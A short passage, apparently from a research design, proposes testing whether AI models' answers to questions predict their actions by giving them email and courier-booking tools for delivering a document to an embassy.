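The researchers can also compare each model's answers with its actions by giving it an email account and a way to book a courier, then asking it to get the document to the embassy. Across many models, selectivity in the questions should predict selectivity in these actions better than general accuracy does. If a model recommended a courier when asked but emailed a scan when told to send the original, that would show that the questions measure how it gives advice and not how it acts.
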